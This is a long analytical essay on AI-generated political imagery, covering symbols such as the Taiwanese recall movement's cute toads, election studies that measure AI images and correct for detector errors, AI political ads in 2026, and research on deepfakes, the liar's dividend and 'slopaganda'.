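Ketagalan Media wrote in June 2024 that it was hard to find any artwork attacking the movement, with or without AI. By June 2025, toads and goblins were common enough for Chang and Weener to treat them as a main finding. They use the term "kawaii toxicity", from the Japanese word for "cute", for presenting a hostile political message through an appealing character.

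People first used "goblin" against the TPP, after allegations of sexual harassment in that party. Then whistleblowers in the DPP accused senior members of their own party, and the word became mainly an insult against the DPP. A television series inspired by the scandal strengthened the association. People still linked goblins with harassment but now applied the symbol to a different party, a change that a more distinctive drawing could not have prevented.

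The toad had two origins. In December 2024, after South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law, the DPP's legislators posted a message describing martial law as a way to "safeguard" constitutional government. Users of South Korean forums were furious, and some called the party a "disgusting toad". President Lai's opponents already had a toad nickname for him, because one Chinese word for toad contains a syllable that sounds like his surname. Each insult made the other easier to remember, and a single cartoon toad could refer to both.

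A cute picture may help such an insult in several ways. Someone who doesn't know the reference sees only a charming toad, so the picture can spread among people who would avoid an openly abusive post. Moderators may also miss the insult. People who do know the reference also enjoy being in on the joke, and anyone who objects can look humourless. Chang and Weener draw on earlier writing arguing that cuteness can make exploitation seem harmless.

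The study gives examples of the technique but doesn't test any of these effects. It doesn't compare a cute toad with an ugly one carrying the same message, or establish how many viewers understood the insult. Animal caricature is much older than AI. At the 2024 protests, Hioe saw signs showing opposition politicians as dogs and Pokémon, so the movement's supporters were doing something similar by hand. The new element is that image generators let people who can't draw make attractive pictures. This could matter a good deal for kawaii toxicity, since a badly drawn toad is much less likely to be cute.

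Cute attacks depend on a shared reference as much as emblems do. Someone who likes the toad and reposts it without knowing the reference hasn't meaningfully joined the attack. If most viewers don't know the reference, a high repost count will exaggerate how far the insult has spread.

### How the recall votes ended

Activists from the movement later campaigned to remove up to 31 legislators, mostly from the KMT, but voters removed none of them. All 24 KMT lawmakers facing a vote on 26 July 2025 kept their seats, as did the mayor of Hsinchu, according to Focus Taiwan's *All 24 KMT lawmakers, Hsinchu mayor survive recall votes* (2025). The remaining seven KMT lawmakers survived the second round on 23 August, as AP reported in *Taiwanese opposition survives another recall vote, and referendum on nuclear power fails*.

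The Threads data stop almost two months before the first round. Chang and Weener finished their paper after both rounds but still described the movement as "transforming symbolic protest into formal oversight". The campaign failed in its aim, but it did get 31 legislators onto a ballot, which took considerable coordination because volunteers had to collect signatures district by district.

Nobody knows how the campaign would have done without the symbols, so the results don't prove that they were useless. The results do suggest that coordinating supporters and persuading other voters are different tasks. A blue bird can help people who already agree to find each other and gather in one street. To win a recall vote, the campaign also had to persuade people outside the movement, many of whom would have recognised the bird as the other side's badge.

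### All Eyes on Rafah

The best-known AI-generated protest image spread in late May 2024, the same week that Taiwan's movement got its name. After an Israeli air strike killed dozens of displaced people in Rafah, in southern Gaza, Instagram users began sharing a picture of an enormous camp in which pale tents spelled out "All eyes on Rafah". News outlets reported more than 40 million shares within a few days, though their totals varied depending on when they checked.

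Here too the words came before the picture. A World Health Organization official had said in February that all eyes were on Rafah, and campaigners had been using the phrase for months. The picture turned the slogan into something people could recognise at a glance. Instagram let users add it to their temporary posts with a couple of taps, so almost everyone shared the same file, which is close to ideal by the matching formula. Users could also tell from a running total of shares that a huge number of others had seen the image, which is the kind of publicity that Chwe thinks creates common knowledge.

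The ease of making images with AI played only a small part in this. It took only one picture, a camp with lettering, which a volunteer illustrator could have drawn in an afternoon. AI may have let the maker respond faster or attempt the picture at all, but Instagram's sharing feature was mainly responsible for its spread.

Sharing the image was also a very weak signal of commitment. It took seconds, and many users were following the example of friends and celebrities, so joining in may have felt safer than staying silent. Critics complained that the tidy rows of tents showed nothing of the real place or its suffering. Supporters could reply that millions of people were willing to post the picture because it showed no blood. The slogan was a call for attention, and it drew a great deal. The number of shares doesn't show whether those users then donated, marched or wrote to a politician.

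### Italian brainrot

The blue bird and the Rafah picture both illustrated words that people already knew. "Italian brainrot", a group of AI-generated characters that spread on social media in early 2025, did not. The characters included Tralalero Tralala, a shark in three blue trainers, and Ballerina Cappucina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Performing Belief, Making Meaning (the DARK TRUTH behind Italian Brainrot Lore)* observes that most memes take an image out of its original context, whereas these characters "never meant anything".

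The characters still became widely recognisable. In one popular type of video, a young person showed older strangers a picture of a character, and they calmly named it as if they knew it well. The joke depended on common knowledge, or at least on pretending that it existed. By September 2025, kiosks at a Second World War memorial in Poland were selling soft toys of the characters.

This is the best evidence that image generators can help create shared symbols from nothing. The characters were strange and easy to tell apart, and anyone could make more pictures of them. No owner controlled the story, so people invented hundreds of contradictory histories. According to the essay, attempts to claim copyright or trademarks mostly ran into uncertainty about whether anyone can own an AI-generated work. People still recognized the characters despite the variety because the names stayed the same,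 as with the blue bird, and because the original videos all used the same artificial voice.

Even so, brainrot is a doubtful model for a political movement. Its fans had to coordinate only on playing along, which required no sacrifice and had no wrong answer. The cultural theorist Daniele Zinni, whom the essay quotes, says the fun lies in "collectively giving attention, for as long as possible, to something so trivial". But people need to be able to tell from a protest emblem which side its user is on and what she is likely to do next, so contradictory stories about that would be a problem.

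For every famous character like Tralalero Tralala, people must have generated a great many that nobody else ever named, though no one has counted them. Cheap generation gave the public more candidates, which probably raised the odds that some would catch on. It gave very little help to anyone who needed a particular character to catch on by a set date, as march organisers usually do.

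## How AI images spread in elections

Election campaigns also need a picture to catch on by a set date, and they have money to promote it. Elections are easier to study than sudden protests because researchers know in advance which names and hashtags to search for. Several teams have used recent elections to estimate how many political images are AI-made, who posts them and how much attention they get. These teams use software to recognise AI images, and its mistakes greatly affect the results.

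### Memes and AI images on Instagram

Chang and colleagues collected 239,526 images that Instagram users posted about the US presidential election between 5 April and 9 August 2024. They found the posts with CrowdTangle, a Meta search tool that closed on 14 August. Their data end almost three months before election day and cover less than three weeks of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

Provenance, a detection tool from OpenAI, labelled each image as AI-made or not, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it was a meme. Two research assistants coded 500 images by hand, and the software's labels were about 85 to 92% accurate when compared with theirs. Accuracy is a limited measure here because the tool flagged only 5.2% of the images as AI-made. If that figure is right, software that called every image human-made would be about 95% accurate, and a random sample of 500 would contain only about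 26 AI images, too few to measure well how many the tool missed.

If the labels are accurate, 15.3% of memes were AI-made, almost four times the rate for other images (about 4%). But memes made up only 10% of the images, so more than two-thirds of the AI images weren't memes.

Chang and colleagues then examined which images went with more likes and comments. A simplified version of their model is:

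log(likes) = a + b × followers + m × meme + g × AI + k × (meme × AI)

Here *meme* and *AI* each equal 1 if the image has that property and 0 otherwise. The meme format was associated with 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more engagement, so *m* is positive. AI images that weren't memes got less engagement, so *g* is negative. The last term, the interaction, was positive, so AI memes got more engagement than the sum of the two separate effects. The paper is inconsistent about whether this extra engagement was more pronounced for likes or for comments.

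Even with a positive interaction, an AI meme beats an ordinary meme from an account of the same size only if the bonus, *k*, outweighs the penalty, *g*. For example, if *m* were 0.30, *g* were −0.10 and *k* were 0.05, an AI meme would gain 0.25 over a plain photograph, while an ordinary meme would gain 0.30.

These findings are also associations, and an account's number of followers predicted engagement better than anything in the picture. The researchers acknowledge that popular accounts may simply use AI more. Both kinds of meme became more common around big events, such as the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July. But his criminal conviction in May set off a larger surge in ordinary memes than in AI ones, perhaps because someone who already has a striking photograph only needs to add a caption.

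Chang and colleagues also picked out 139 leading accounts, each in the top 50 for number of posts, total likes or average likes. Memes made up 27.6% of these accounts' images, compared with 10% for all users, and AI images made up 8.4%, compared with 5.2%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the meme share for all users as 13.7%.) Many of the leading accounts were entertainment or gossip pages rather than traditional news outlets, which used far fewer memes.

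Even for these accounts, most memes were not hits. The average meme got 11,653 likes, but half got 426 or fewer. Relative to audience size, memes still got more likes than images of politicians, at about 9 per 1,000 followers compared with about 6.

### Generative memesis

The older way to make a meme is to change the words on a familiar image, such as a film still or a comic panel. With an image generator, a person can make a new image for every joke. Chang and colleagues define "generative memesis" in two ways. The narrower definition, which fits this practice, is the use of generative AI to create spreadable media instead of editing existing images. Under the broader definition, customised AI visuals replace the memes that people pass to one another.

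Their examples fit the narrower definition better. One AI meme put Trump on a poster parodying the film *Back to the Future*, another put Harris's face on a famous women's rights poster, and a third showed Joe Biden's head on a cyborg "being prepared for the presidential debate". For comparison, they give an ordinary meme that used a portrait of Elizabeth I with a line about Harris never having given birth.

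In two of the three AI examples, the generator made it easier to put a politician into a poster, but the joke still depended on viewers already knowing the original, much as the Taiwanese toad depended on its pun. The cyborg is a better example of a frame that someone could make from scratch.

The broader definition describes a practice that was still rare by 2024. About 85% of the memes in the data were not made with AI, and an AI-made picture can spread by ordinary copying, as the Rafah image did. Generative memesis is a useful name for a new way to start a meme, but people still spread the results by copying them.

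### Supporting one side and attacking the other

Chang and colleagues used GPT to label each caption as supporting or attacking Democrats or Republicans, with 92% accuracy. The table shows the percentage of AI-generated memes for each kind of message, apparently out of all memes of that kind.

| Leaning | Supporting own party | Attacking the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 16% | 14% |
| Republican | 11% | 15.5% |

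One study concludes that Democratic-leaning users tended to use AI to support their own side, while Republican-leaning users tended to use it to attack the other. The difference is 4.5 percentage points for Republican-leaning users and only 2 for Democratic-leaning users, which is small given the errors in the labels.

The labels also describe captions rather than people, so a left-wing user's caption attacking Biden over the war in Gaza, one of the most engaging subjects in the data, would count as Republican-leaning. The safest reading is that AI was least common in memes praising Republicans and about equally common in the rest.

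### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector catches a share *d* of AI images and wrongly flags a share *f* of all other images. The share it flags is then a mixture of correct detections and false alarms, and the true share is:

true AI share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f)

When AI images are rare, false alarms matter far more than missed images. If 5% of images are AI-made, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about as many false alarms as correct detections.

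This affects the most widely cited estimate for X. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied posts about the US election from 1 July to 30 September 2024. The researchers gave GPT-4o about 2.5 million images and asked whether each was AI-generated. In a test on 2,400 other images, half of them AI-generated, the model had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of AI images a detector catches with the share of the images it flags that are AI-generated. On X, the model flagged 12.3% of the images it was able to judge as AI-generated.

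The test was probably easier than the real task. Its AI images came from DALL·E and Midjourney collections and a set of generated faces, and its other images came from a general web collection. Election posts include many edited photographs and polished graphics that software could mistake for AI-generated ones.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, report that a human check of Chen and colleagues' method found 6.5% false positives and 1.6% false negatives. The true share of AI images on X was about 6% if the method wrongly flagged 6.5% of all human-made images, but almost 12% if 6.5% of the flagged images were human-made. The apparent difference between X and Instagram could therefore be real or mostly due to detection errors.

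The best-tested estimate comes from *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026), for which Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues collected 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. They use "deepfake" for any AI-made image, including harmless jokes. They trained their own detector on more than five million images and tested it on 163 AI images and 1,057 real ones from the same social media posts. It correctly identified 77.9% of the AI images and 99.2% of the real ones.

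The detector flagged 5.9% of the Canadian images, which the formula corrects to about 6.6%. The correction raises the share on X from 7.9% to about 9% but lowers it on Bluesky from 2.2% to 1.8%, because over a third of the images flagged on Bluesky would be false alarms. Livernoche and colleagues note that many of the flagged images they classed as non-political were simple logo edits or overlays, so even this detector may have counted pictures that few people would call AI art.

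### Images from the candidates themselves

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied 12,977 candidates for federal, state and city offices in the US from 2023 to 2025. They collected text and images from the candidates' websites and X accounts, and text from their emails. They left out video, and their data end before the 2026 midterm campaign.

They used GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to find AI images and tested it on 340 images from Chen and colleagues' data, half of them with an AI label. The model missed about a third of the AI images. Its false positives made up 5.2% of the whole test set, or about 10% of the images without an AI label.

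The model flagged 6.1% of the 104,562 images in the candidates' material. Its false alarm rate must have been lower here than in the test, or it would have flagged more. Some of its apparent mistakes in the test may have been errors in the older labels. But false alarms could still account for most of the 6.1%, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how many of the candidates' images were AI-made.

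| Study | Material | Flagged as AI | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Instagram, April to August 2024 | 5.2% | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues | X, July to September 2024 | 12.3% | About 6% to 12% |
| Livernoche and colleagues | X, Bluesky and Reddit, April 2025 | 5.9% | About 7% |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Candidates' websites and X posts, 2023 to 2025 | 6.1% | Unknown |

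The same problem weakens a finding about disclosure. Two of the researchers looked at 505 X posts with images that software had flagged as AI-made, and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform in any of them. But a candidate has nothing to disclose about a real photograph that the software mistook for AI. If only 100 of the 505 images were AI-made, the result would still suggest that disclosure was rare, but the evidence would be much weaker.

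Comparisons between groups of candidates are somewhat more reliable, since the detector probably made similar mistakes for each group. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each campaign a score from 0 to 1 for how much of its text and imagery appeared to be AI-made. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers, which suggests that AI appeals more to people trying to get noticed. Republicans scored only 5% higher than Democrats.

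Money made very little difference to how much candidates used AI. Candidates with about $238,000 scored 4% higher than those with about $20,000. If AI mainly helped campaigns that couldn't afford designers, the poorer campaigns should have used more of it. Only four candidates reported paying for a tool that could make images or graphics, but the available spending records covered just four states and the federal government, and such records don't show the use of free tools.

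False alarms can hide real differences, however. Suppose 1% of one party's images and 2% of the other's are AI-made, and false alarms add 5 percentage points to each. The detector would flag 6% and 7%, so a twofold difference would look like a 17% difference. The real gaps between parties and between rich and poor campaigns could therefore be larger than the small gaps measured.

### Who shares AI images on X

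According to Chen and colleagues, 10% of "image sharers" on X accounted for 80% of the AI images. The numbers add up only if the 10% refers to everyone who shared any image, AI or not, which is a larger group than a tenth of the people who shared AI images. About 88,000 people shared at least one AI image, and together they shared about 275,000. If a tenth of them had shared 80% of the images, the other 79,000 would have shared only 55,000, less than one each.

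About 38,000 people, roughly 43% of those who shared any AI images, accounted for 80% of the AI images shared. The average AI sharer posted about three in three months. Sharing was spread fairly widely, much more so than for fake news in 2016, when about 0.1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of it, according to a study that Chen and colleagues cite.

Among the most influential accounts posting AI images on X, more leaned right than left. Chen and colleagues measured influence with the h-index, which was first devised for scientists' publications. An account has an h-index of 10 if at least 10 of its posts with AI images each got at least 10 reposts. Of the 128 accounts in the top 1%, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. The top accounts for AI-generated text were almost evenly split, 77 to 74, so the politics of X's users as a whole can't fully explain the rightward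 lean for images.

About 83% of the 128 accounts paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. Some of their reach may therefore have come from the subscription. The top accounts also showed more signs of automation than other accounts that shared AI images, according to software that scores accounts from 0 to 1. Their scores clustered around 0.2 and 0.6, and a score above 0.5 suggests automation. The software could assess only accounts created before May 2023.

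Canada had a similar partisan difference. Livernoche and colleagues used a language model to infer each user's politics from five recent posts. Their detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts as AI-generated, and 3.9% from left-leaning ones. But right-leaning users were mostly on X, where AI images were common on both sides, and many left-leaning users were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare. On X alone, the rates were 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones. On Bluesky, left-leaning accounts had a slightly higher rate than right-leaning ones.

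If left-leaning users had been spread across the platforms as right-leaning users were, their overall rate would have been about 6.2%, and the gap would have shrunk from 5.4 points to about 3. Platform choice therefore explains a little under half of the partisan difference. Canada's right-leaning users still posted more AI images than others on the same site.

### How many people see them

AI images made up 7.9% of the image posts that Livernoche and colleagues collected from X, but six months later they had 0.5% of the views. The average AI post therefore got about one-seventeenth as many views as the average post with another image. Removal doesn't explain the difference, since 13.8% of AI posts and 13.0% of the others had disappeared by then.

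The difference is more likely due to who posted the images. Most users who shared many AI images had small followings, while a news photograph from a large outlet can reach millions. The comparison doesn't adjust for followers, so it can't show that an account would lose views by switching from photographs to AI images. Chang and colleagues did adjust for followers on Instagram and still found less engagement with AI images that weren't memes.

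Views also varied with the apparent purpose of the post, which Livernoche and colleagues used a model to classify. Just under half of the flagged posts were non-political or "benign", a category that included harmless political jokes and illustrations. These had the highest typical view counts. Defamatory and hateful images mostly reached very few people, and politically harmful AI images of all kinds got about 0.1% of all views on X.

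Fabricated scenes that looked like real news were less common, but they got more views than most other political categories. The total share of views can therefore understate the importance of a few convincing fakes.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Advertisers can pay to show people a picture or video that would never have spread by itself, so figures on AI advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections measure something different from the studies of posts. The figures cover only videos, and they count what campaigns spent on showing each ad, excluding the cost of making it.

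The main count of political ads that use AI comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Its staff searched for ads with AI disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. The group gives no error rate and calls its total an undercount, because staff can't always tell whether an ad used AI.

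In May 2026 the group had found 33 AI ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164 ads and almost $80 million in spending. By 11 October the count had reached 220 videos and more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a final figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

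That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. The AI ads that researchers found still accounted for less than 3% of total ad spending for the cycle, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts at more than $7 billion.

The average ad in the October count had a budget of more than $600,000. Most of this money bought television time and online ad space, which AI has not made cheaper. The count also includes an ad's whole budget even if AI generated only a few seconds of the ad. An ad that replaces stock footage with a generated handshake counts the same way as one by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for senator in Texas. Paxton's ad showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave.

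More than 70% of the 220 videos had no disclaimer saying they used AI. In September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, and these ads made up 78% of the spending. The true share without disclaimers is probably higher, because the researchers searched for disclaimers and so were more likely to find ads that had them.

### Why Republicans bought most of the AI ads

Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending in the October count. Deck gives their final share as 90% of the ads. To reach that share, they would have had to make at least 200 more ads in the last few weeks while nobody else made any, so the 90% may be a share of the spending instead. Either way, the imbalance is much larger than any that researchers have found in ordinary users' posts.

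Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to tolerate AI ads because their leaders support the technology. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force". Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Democrats had hardly used AI in ads by April, and that many of the party's operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs.

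The way researchers found the ads may exaggerate the difference. Journalists are more likely to write about a fabricated speech than an AI-generated handshake, so a party that makes more attack ads with fabricated speech will have more of its AI ads on the list. This bias is unlikely to explain a ratio of four to one or more.

The difference between the parties seems to come largely from decisions by party professionals. On Instagram in 2024, memes supporting Democrats were the most likely to be AI-made, and candidates of the two parties had nearly equal scores in Gueorguieva and colleagues' data. Evidence from X and Canada points to more AI images from the right, but by smaller margins. If Democratic consultants change their minds, the gap in advertising could close within one election.

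### Germany's 2025 campaign

*Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026), a news item from ZeMKI, a media research centre at the University of Bremen, describes Simon Kruschinski's analysis of about 69,000 AI-generated posts from 5,000 accounts during Germany's 2025 election campaign. Accounts of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) published 7% of these posts.

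Stephanie Geise, a member of the centre, found three recurring uses in these posts: flattering stereotypes, hostile stereotypes and attacks on political opponents. She says far-right parties have fewer scruples about ethically questionable methods. The centre says that the AfD has been especially quick to take advantage of AI, and that other parties benefit less, partly because they keep to ethical principles.

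The 7% doesn't show that the AfD gained from AI, though it may well have. It amounts to about 4,800 posts, which would be a lot if the party ran 2% of the accounts and few if it ran 15%. It also leaves out posts that supporters made for the party from their own accounts, and the centre's summary doesn't give the detector's error rate or the number of views. Showing that the party gained would require evidence of how many people saw its posts and how other parties' posts compared.

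### Citizens' images and campaigns' money

The X data are the best evidence that ordinary people took part. Tens of thousands of accounts shared AI images about the 2024 election, and most shared only a few. But the researchers counted accounts that shared images, whether or not they had made them, and some of those accounts were probably automated. The Canadian data are even less useful for finding new participants, because Livernoche and colleagues excluded X users with fewer than 100 followers, a group likely to include many people who had just started posting about politics.

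Many people posted AI images during elections, but that didn't bring the images wide attention. On X in Canada, the accounts that posted the most AI images usually had small audiences. Large accounts and paying advertisers already had audiences or could buy them, and AI made their material cheaper to produce.

Campaigns and their supporters can also work together. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes the campaign of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California who became prominent partly through AI videos of himself and his opponents in scenes inspired by comic books. Fans made many of the videos, and Pratt shared some of them on his own pages. Cheap tools let fans make videos that a campaign would once have had to commission, and Pratt could choose which ones to show his followers.

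## How cheap images can damage political information

A political image can do harm without reaching millions of people or changing an election result. It can deceive viewers about an event, give a politician an excuse to dismiss real evidence, make contempt for an opponent seem normal, or make one person's opinion look widely shared. Low cost matters much more for some of these harms than for others.

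### Fakes that people take for real events

People treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, so a realistic picture of an invented event can change what they believe and do. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites an AP report that a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled the US stock market in May 2023. Investors who sell within minutes of seeing such a picture lose money even if they learn the truth an hour later.

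False beliefs are more dangerous in a war. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated alongside genuine ones during the attacks on Iran in June 2025. Some of Israel's own evacuation notices were vague or inaccurate, and others came at night during a communications blackout. Residents of Tehran had to decide quickly, with very little information, whether a warning was real.

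How well people spot fakes depends heavily on the pictures they see. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult images, and 165 people classified them correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. People did much better in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), a web experiment from late 2025 and early 2026. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that more than 1,600 people recognised 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. It also found that the newest AI models were more accurate than young adults, though their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

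Portraits are an easier test than news pictures. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 58% of AI images of everyday life but only 40% of those on sensitive subjects such as war, disasters and political events. Studying a few examples raised their overall success with AI images from 42% to 56%, which is still too low to make them reliable judges.

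People can fail to spot a fake image without believing the claim that comes with it. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. People who also saw a warning believed the posts' main claims less than those who didn't, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. The experiments can't show how much belief the images themselves created, because no group read the same claims without them.

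*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) included a comparison of this kind, but with videos. Participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. In another experiment, a fictional vegan influencer admitted she had been seen eating meat. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

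| Video | Warning | Official (275 people) | Influencer (223 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake | This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | General | 82.1% | – |
| Real | This video is a deepfake (false) | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession inaudible | None | 10.4% | – |

The deepfake of the official raised the share by 76 percentage points over the control group, and telling people it was fake removed just over half of that increase. In an earlier experiment with 175 people, 52 of those who saw the flagged deepfake agreed it was fake, but more than half of them still relied on the confession to conclude that the official was guilty.

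These results probably exaggerate the effect in real politics. Participants knew almost nothing about the official, whereas voters usually know something about a candidate. The scenario was also fictional, so some people may have treated the clip as part of a story about a guilty man. Each group in the table had only 34 to 60 people.

Corrections are hard to strengthen. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a deepfake in which a witness accused someone of a crime, and found that a warning worked no better when viewers were given further reasons to distrust the witness. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI model about a false news story made people less likely to believe it, but did not give them a lasting ability to spot other false stories. People may therefore need a new correction for each new fake.

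Forgers have a cost advantage over fact-checkers. If a fact-checker earns $30 an hour and spends two hours on one picture, the check costs as much as generating more than 1,100 high-quality images. This comparison overstates the problem, because fact-checkers can ignore the many fakes that hardly anyone sees. Cheap generation probably helps forgers most just after an event, before reporters arrive to take real photographs. A skilled person could always make one convincing fake, but rarely that quickly.

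### Real photographs that people dismiss

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. They add that Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and that states with a record of lying find it harder to be believed when they tell the truth.

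In July, a Fox News reporter asked President Trump about images from the site that appeared to show fragments of American Tomahawk missiles. Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but said the images might be AI-generated. Novak (2026), in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*, writes that there is no evidence they were, and quotes an earlier remark by Trump: "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

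The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as AI-made. Trump's vague suggestion is hard to refute because he didn't say which images he meant or what was wrong with them. French President Emmanuel Macron was similarly vague in October 2026, when he accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of riots in France. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, notes that he didn't identify any. Some fakes may well have been circulating, but nobody could check his claim, which could also cast doubt on genuine footage.

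Ordinary people have fewer ways to defend themselves. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being AI-generated. They pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, which is common on cheap textiles. According to Alimardani and Rigot, he spent hours proving that he was real.

Whether false denials work depends on the evidence against them. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched videos of real political scandals, then read a statement in which the politician called the story fake. Some statements stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, while others blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to rally. Both kinds increased support for the politician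 when people had only read about the scandal. They mostly failed against video, although the appeal to supporters had some effect in one experiment.

AI may explain little of the gain. Claiming that a story was fake worked better than apologising or staying silent, but the researchers conclude only that it worked at least as well as a plain denial. The claim did not reduce people's general trust in the media, and a fact-check could eliminate the gain. But the researchers submitted the first version of their paper in April 2022, before most people had seen realistic AI images, and viewers might now find it easier to doubt a video. The experiments also didn't include still photographs, which are the evidence in dispute in Minab.

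People can reject a false denial for reasons other than picture quality. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a tweet by the Sudanese politician Ardol, who claimed that an opponent had used publicly available voice samples to fake a recording. Most of the commenters who discussed the claim rejected it because they thought AI at the time could not produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon. That argument will become less convincing as models improve, and people who reply to a politician's tweet are not a typical audience.

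General warnings about fakes can also damage trust in real evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, telling people that deepfakes exist lowered their belief in the official's guilt by 0.60 standard deviations even when the video was real. The warning did not make them any more likely to say that the video was fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% flagged the fake and no other video, and nearly half flagged more than one.

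When AI images are rare, people's false alarms can outnumber their correct detections, just as a detector's can. Suppose a feed contains 100 news images, of which seven are AI-made, roughly the share in the Canadian election data. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people recognised 40% of AI images of sensitive subjects and 79% of real ones. At those rates, they would flag about 22 of the 100 images as AI, and about 19 of those would be real. The actual number may be lower, because people scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious than people in an experiment about fakes. But some real pictures look unlikely. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), many participants at first thought a real photograph of Trump at McDonald's was fabricated.

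Falsely calling a real picture fake has never cost money, but cheap image generation makes the claim more believable because many people have used the tools and know how easily someone could have made the picture. The person making the claim doesn't have to generate anything, and further price cuts would make very little difference to this harm.

### Propaganda that nobody takes literally

Many political AI images aren't meant to fool anyone. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) introduced the word for propaganda made from "AI slop", the mass-produced content that fills many social media feeds. The paper defines slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. *Slopagande* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) quotes this definition in French. The definition also covers deceptive images, but openly unreal ones raise a separate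 question, because viewers who know a scene is invented won't believe it happened.

Al Yafai and El-Kholy (2026), in *Slopaganda Comes of Age*, call Trump the "slopagandist in chief". He has posted dozens of AI images and videos, including one of himself dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. They argue that such images let him mythologise his own acts without waiting for photographers or painters. His opponents use similar methods. Supporters of Iran's government have made animated videos in which a Lego version of Trump sinks into a pile of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Many of these videos have received millions of views.

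The White House has also defended a realistic altered picture by calling it a meme. In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The White House then posted an altered version in which she was crying. When critics objected, a White House communications official replied that the "memes will continue", according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026). David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the reporter that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke and avoid criticism.

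The defence is weak because some viewers can take the altered photograph as evidence. It showed a real arrest and gave a false impression of how a real woman had behaved, whereas nobody could mistake the fighter-jet video for a record of a real flight. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's posts, said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the picture as a meme, but their grandparents might ask about it because it looked real.

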